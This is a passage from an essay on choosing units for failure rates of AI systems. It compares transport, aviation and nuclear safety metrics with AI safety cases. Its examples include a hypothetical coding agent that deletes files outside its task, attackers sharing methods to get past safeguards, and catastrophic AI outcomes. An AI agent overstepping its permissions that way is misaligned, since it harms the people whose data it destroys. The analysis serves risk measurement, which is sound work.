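However much testing is done, the resulting bound applies only to the model and the traffic in the test. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and strictly speaking, each one restarts the count of clean responses. The developer can argue that the new version resembles the old one, but this is a prior belief and needs its own justification.

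What users ask for can also change after release. Suppose that three months in, a new feature attracts a kind of request that was absent from the test, and these requests account for one response in 10,000. At $10^{12}$ responses a year, the test provides no evidence about 100 million of them, however large it was. Showing that the chance of a failure among those 100 million is below 1% would take another 30 billion test responses without a failure, all to requests of the new kind.

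Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Engineers can't solve this with stress tests, as they can for a bridge, because software usually has no single kind of load to increase. Butler and Finelli write that if the failure probability changes over time, engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant probability.

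### One update, one observation

Tests of separate runs also don't sample the causes those runs share. If a faulty update makes some responses fail in one year out of ten, the chance of a failure in the coming year is at least 10%, even if today's version has given $3\times10^{14}$ responses without a failure.

Butler and Finelli describe a similar problem with backup software. Three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, joint failures should occur about three times in ten billion hours. But if a shared weakness raises the real rate to one in ten million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years and would most likely still see no joint failure. The results would seem to support independence, even though the estimate that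 assumes it would be more than 300 times too low.

A developer who makes five updates a year and wants the yearly chance of a faulty one to stay below 1% has to keep the chance per update below 0.2%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 updates without a fault, which would take 300 years. After five clean updates, the developer can rule out only failure rates above 45% per update at the same confidence.

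## Which unit fits which risk

A failure rate helps with a decision if its unit is large enough to contain the whole harm and matches what someone has to decide about. For example, a company considering whether to let an agent work on its database overnight needs the failure rate per run, because it is deciding whether to allow a run, and a run is long enough for the agent to delete something and cause a real loss. Nobody at the company decides about single actions, and a yearly rate would cover hundreds of nights on which the company could still change its mind.

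The rule is harder to apply when the two requirements point to different units, or when the risk builds up unevenly within a unit. Transport statisticians have faced both problems.

### Kilometres and journeys

The table compares the safety of flying and other ways to travel, using deaths per kilometre and deaths per journey in 1999. The per-kilometre figures come from Plus, a British mathematics magazine, and the per-journey figures come from a parliamentary answer in Hansard (2002).

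| Mode | Deaths per billion passenger-kilometres | Deaths per 100 million passenger journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.02 | 6 |
| Rail | 0.9 | 2 |
| Car | 2.8 | 4 |
| On foot | 49 | 4 |

Per kilometre, flying was 140 times as safe as driving, but per journey it was one and a half times as dangerous. The results differ because journeys by air are much longer. Dividing one column by the other gives an average journey of about 3,000 km by air, 14 km by car and 800 metres on foot.

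The ranking per journey is unstable, since so few airline passengers die. UK airlines had no passenger deaths in 1998 and four per 100 million journeys in 2000. Averaged over the three years, a flight was slightly safer than a car journey and two and a half times as dangerous as a train journey. The ranking per kilometre has held up better. In the official British figures for 2011 to 2021, published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, air travel rounds to 0.0 deaths per billion kilometres every year, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for rail and 1.1 to 1.4 for cars. (Adding serious injuries for 2021 gives 103 for rail and 18 for cars, but the Department for Transport's *Modal comparisons* warns that coverage and definitions vary between modes.)

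Measuring deaths per hour changes the comparison again. In older EU figures from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), air travel had a tenth of the death rate of cars per kilometre but a higher rate per hour, at 36.5 deaths per 100 million hours compared with 30 for cars.

The choice of unit depends on when the danger occurs. In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) looked at the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006. Only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. A long flight is therefore about as risky as a short one. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is roughly three times as risky as flying there directly, although the distance is practically the same. Barnett prefers to measure the risk of death per flight. On a motorway, by contrast, the risk is spread almost evenly along the trip, as Perkins reported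 in Science News.

A traveller can combine the per-journey and per-kilometre rates. If a flight in 1999 had a risk of six in 100 million whatever its length, and driving had a risk of 2.8 in a billion per kilometre, the two were equally dangerous at a distance of about 21 km. Flying was therefore safer on any trip where people would realistically choose between a car and a plane, even though the table shows more deaths per journey by air.

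In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing object to simple comparisons of this kind because long car trips mostly use the safest roads and drivers vary widely in how much risk they run. They also found that the most widely quoted rate for air counted passenger deaths per passenger-mile, while the one for roads counted all deaths per vehicle-mile. Still, even if the road risk were ten times lower, the break-even distance would rise only to about 210 km.

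### Failure on demand, per hour and per year

IEC 61508, the standard for safety equipment, limits failures per demand for rarely needed equipment and dangerous failures per hour for the rest. At level 3, the second strictest of its four safety levels, the limit is one failure per 1,000 demands or one dangerous failure per 10 million hours (Intertek, 2026).

The split depends on when a failure causes harm. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives two examples: a chemical plant's protection system, which works on demand, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls, which work continuously. A broken protection system does no harm until the plant needs it, and Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the fault may stay hidden for a long time. Broken flight controls can endanger the aircraft at once.

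A filter that blocks requests for weapon instructions resembles the plant's protection system. Its useful failure rate is the share of dangerous requests that get through. Dividing those misses by all messages would give a tiny number that mostly measures how rare such requests are.

The boundary of one demand per year is awkward, however, as Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* shows. Take a device that nobody tests for 20 years, or 175,200 hours. If it breaks at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it is already broken at a random moment in that time is about

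$$\frac{175{,}200\,\lambda}{2}=87{,}600\,\lambda$$

To keep this below one in 1,000, $\lambda$ must be below $1.1\times10^{-8}$. But if the plant needs the device slightly more than once a year, the hourly limit applies, and a $\lambda$ of just under $10^{-7}$ is enough. The requirement is therefore about nine times stricter when the plant needs the device less often. According to NTNU and SINTEF, two Norwegian research institutions, a related standard for the process industry permits either measure for frequently used equipment, without guidance on which to choose.

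The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets the limit for a catastrophic failure condition at around one in a billion per flight hour. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains where this limit comes from. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours, and perhaps a tenth of these involved aircraft systems. The target for all systems together became one accident per 10 million flight hours. Dividing that among an assumed 100 failure conditions gives one in a billion per flight hour for each.

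The target concerns the whole fleet, and the flight hour is only a convenient unit for expressing it. Sofema Aviation Services (2024) reproduces the European wording, under which nobody should expect such a failure "during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type". Littlewood and Strigini calculated that one failure condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the same fleet would average about ten accidents in that time. An AI developer who sets a separate limit for each kind of failure has to add up those limits in the same way.

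Hours are also a poor unit for dangers that arise only during one part of a flight. Suppose a landing system fails catastrophically once in 100 million landings. Averaged over ten-hour flights, that is one failure in a billion hours, which would meet the FAA's limit. The FAA doesn't allow this averaging. The manufacturer has to calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, however long the flight, so this system's failure rate would be ten times the limit.

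Nuclear regulators use the reactor-year. A policy paper from the US regulator, the NRC, cites a goal of at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The unit suits a regulator that licenses reactors one at a time. But 100 reactors that only just met the goal would still average one such accident per century. The figure per reactor also does not show whether several reactors at one site would fail together. Interest in safety goals for whole sites has grown since the Fukushima accident.

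### Units for five kinds of risk

| Risk | Unit | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered factual errors | Claim or response | Expected count |
| Harm to a vulnerable person | User over a stated period | Share of vulnerable users who come to harm |
| Misuse by a determined attacker | Attack campaign with a stated budget | Probability of success |
| Damage by an agent | Run, or hour with given permissions | Share of runs, or number of incidents per hour |
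| Irreversible catastrophe | Deployment-year | Probability of at least one |

**Factual errors.** A wrong date in an answer misleads one reader, and a developer can add up such errors to compare models or plan corrections. If the errors are minor, it hardly matters whether they cluster. But suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot to find ten precedents for a court filing, and the judge throws out the whole filing if any of them is invented. One invented precedent then does all the harm, so the lawyer needs the failure rate per filing. If 1% of precedents are invented, independently of one another, 9.6% of filings contain at least one. The developer may still prefer the rate per precedent.

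**Vulnerable people.** A person may slip into a delusion over weeks of conversations that each look fairly harmless. The unit therefore has to be the person, and the denominator should include only people at risk. If one user in 1,000 is vulnerable and 2% of vulnerable users come to harm in a year, the share of all users is 0.002%. Most readers would find that figure reassuring, but it is low mainly because few users are vulnerable.

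A single response can also do the harm, for example by encouraging a suicidal person to act on their thoughts. The developer then also needs the failure rate per response to messages from people in crisis, since it can change how the model responds. The period is hard to choose, because a week is too short to show a slow decline, but over a year the developer will have changed the model several times. The developer could follow each person for a fixed time, such as 90 days from the first sign of distress, but not if it analyses every conversation separately for privacy, as Sharma and colleagues did.

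**Attackers.** A determined attacker continues after a refusal, so the useful figure is the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. It should specify the attacker's skill, time and access to the model as well as the number of attempts. A single campaign is too small a unit when attackers share their methods. Suppose 200 attackers each have a 1% chance of finding a way past the safeguards. If they keep their methods to themselves, the expected number of successes is two. But there is an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and if the first to do so publishes a method that works for everyone, all 200 can use it. The expected number of successes could then be as high as 173. When methods spread, the unit has to be all campaigns until the developer blocks the method.

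**Agents.** When someone gives an agent a task and gets back a result, the unit is the run. An agent that monitors servers day and night has no separate runs, so its operator has to count hours, as engineers do for equipment in continuous use. The count should include only the hours when the agent could do the damage in question. If an agent spends 990 hours with permission only to read files and ten hours with permission to delete them, one wrongful deletion is a rate of 0.1% per hour of operation, but 10% per hour with permission to delete. Averaging over all 1,000 hours therefore understates the risk during the hours when the agent can delete files.

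An hourly rate also makes sense only if risk accumulates with time, as it does on a motorway. An agent's risk may instead be concentrated at a few moments, such as when it deploys new code, and the number of those moments would then be a better measure of exposure.

Some damage appears only after the run. An agent may leave a bug that causes a program to lose customers' orders three months later. The run is still the right unit, because the company decides whether to start each run, but an evaluator who checks the results on the same day will report too low a failure rate. The report should therefore include how long the evaluator waited before checking.

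**Catastrophes.** For a harm that nobody can undo, the developer should estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe per deployment-year, because the decision is whether to deploy the system at all, or to keep it running. An average over many years is little use for this decision.

A deployment-year estimate should include later harm that results from events in that year. For example, thieves might copy a model's weights in its third week of service and use them for an attack two years later, when the developer may have long since withdrawn the model. The estimate also covers only one system. If ten developers each run a system with an independent 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year and nearly 10% over ten years.

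Aviation rules have another safeguard that would make sense for AI. The FAA requires manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure has a low calculated probability and that no single failure could cause it. A developer could similarly arrange its controls so that no single faulty update could cause a catastrophe. This would be valuable because nobody has enough data to estimate how often such updates occur.

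### Probabilities without a period

The AI literature is less settled. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could justify deploying an advanced AI system. It defines a *safety case* as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold during a "deployment window", the time for which the system operates in a given setting. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a way to weigh a language model's usefulness against its costs and risks. The table compares the limits in these papers with those for aircraft and reactors.

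| Source | Probability | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | About one in a billion | Flight hour | One hour |
| NRC | One in 10,000 | Reactor | One year |
| Clymer and colleagues | For example, 0.1% | Whole deployment | Deployment window of unspecified length |
| Abbas and colleagues, formula | A maximum for each critical kind of failure | Request | None |
| Abbas and colleagues, examples | Words such as "very low" | None | None |

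Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk of a catastrophe for the whole "macrosystem", which is the right unit. It can include millions of copies of a model, other software and the people who review the model's output. The developer first assesses whether any part could cause a catastrophe on its own and then whether several parts could do so together, so the calculation can include correlated failures.

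The length of the window matters as much as the 0.1%. If each window lasts a month and regulators keep renewing it at the same threshold, the permitted risk is 1.2% in a year and 11% in ten years. If the window lasts ten years, the permitted risk is about 0.01% a year, 120 times lower than with monthly windows. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to reassess the system before extending a window, and auditors to monitor it in the meantime. But if each reassessment covers only the next window, it would not limit the total risk. A regulator could solve this by setting a yearly limit and dividing it among the windows.

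They also recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes. For example, they say the total disempowerment of humanity should have a much lower threshold than an accident with 10 to 100 deaths. As a model, they reproduce an aviation chart that sorts risks by severity and likelihood, with likelihood given in words from "frequent" to "extremely improbable". To use such a chart for AI, evaluators would have to agree on a number and a period for each word, as aviation regulators have done with the flight hour.

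Abbas and colleagues treat severe harms as a budget that a developer must not exceed, however useful the system is. This is sensible, but they set the budget as a probability per request, and their description of a deployment doesn't include the number of requests. A limit of one severe clinical error per million requests would allow one error per century at a clinic with 10,000 requests a year, and 100 errors a year at a national health service with 100 million.

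The worked examples are even looser, with a budget of "very low" for irreversible actions by a customer-service agent and "extremely low" for severe errors by a clinical assistant. Two hospitals could both claim to meet the "extremely low" standard even if one had a thousand times the other's error rate.

### Growing use

The failure rate per use can fall while the total number of failures rises. Even a small change in use can make the two figures differ. Road Safety GB's *Data shows slight fall in road deaths in 2024* (2025) reports that 1,602 people died on British roads that year, 1% fewer than the year before, while deaths per vehicle-mile fell by 3%, so traffic must have grown by about 2%. Driving a given distance became 3% safer, but hospitals and families dealt with only 1% fewer deaths.

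Dividing failures by use avoids penalising a system for being popular. If two chatbots give equally good answers but one has ten times as many users, that one will have ten times as many failures. Growth can also reduce overall harm when people switch from something more dangerous. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had covered over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026 and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. At the same rates, ten times as many miles would lead to about 1,850 injury crashes, which looks worse as a total but is about 8,410 fewer than human drivers would have had.

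This argument depends on what the new use replaces. Cheap driverless taxis may lead people to make trips that they would otherwise not have made, and every crash on such a trip is an additional one. At Waymo's reported rates, crashes would increase overall only if more than 82% of the miles were additional, so its argument has plenty of room. (These are the company's own figures, and they depend on its choice of human benchmark.)

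Chatbots have no such benchmark for most of what they do. Some people who tell a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts would otherwise have told a friend or a doctor, and others would have told nobody. Until researchers know how these groups would have fared without the chatbot, they cannot conclude from a low failure rate per message that more messages are good for these people.

The case for totals is that they reflect how much harm people suffer overall. If a developer halves the failure rate while use quadruples, twice as many people get hurt. A developer can also lower the rate without preventing any failures by adding harmless uses, such as a spell-checker that could produce billions of safe responses a day.

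The choice of measure might not matter if all the measures rose and fell together. Barnett tested this for aviation by calculating nine safety measures for each year from 1987 to 2006. Six correlated only moderately with the risk of death per flight, between 0.35 and 0.57. The two that counted all accidents, including non-fatal ones, had a slightly negative correlation with it.

Barnett also argues against publishing a mixture of measures and letting readers form an overall impression, because some of the measures rest on false assumptions. His objection applies to different measures of the same thing, such as a passenger's chance of dying on the next flight. The rate per use and the yearly total measure different things, so developers should publish both. Engineers can use the rate to find out whether a new version is safer, and regulators and hospitals need the total to plan for the harm.

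For catastrophes, the total risk per year has to take priority. If society can accept only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, a system with ten times as much use needs a failure rate per use that is ten times lower. This penalises popular systems, but they have more opportunities to cause a catastrophe.

Readers can also convert a figure themselves if it is reported with the exposure, such as miles driven. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days while driving over 4 million miles a week. That is about one crash prevented per 4.6 million miles, a rate readers can apply to a fleet of any size.

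### What to publish with a failure rate

To convert a failure rate, readers need six pieces of information. The table shows them for a hypothetical coding agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes a file outside its task, even if someone restores it later |
| Denominator | 400,000 runs, of which 50,000 had permission to delete files |
| Exposure | An average of 120 completions per run; 2 million runs with that permission expected next year |
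| Clustering | 31 deletions in 12 runs; 7 of those runs followed the same faulty update |
| Safeguards | Automatic permission checks, but no human approval |
| Period | January to March, with two versions of the model |

From this, a company that plans to give the agent permission to delete files can calculate that 12 in 50,000 such runs, or 0.024%, went wrong. If conditions stay the same, the developer should expect about 480 affected runs next year. Without the faulty update, the estimate would be about 200, so more than half of the 480 depends on whether the developer makes a similar mistake again. A customer that requires human approval for every deletion can tell that the rate does not apply to its own use.

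The developer could also have divided the 31 deletions by all 48 million completions and published only the result, "fewer than 0.0001% of completions". That figure would have been true, but nobody could have calculated any of the others from it.
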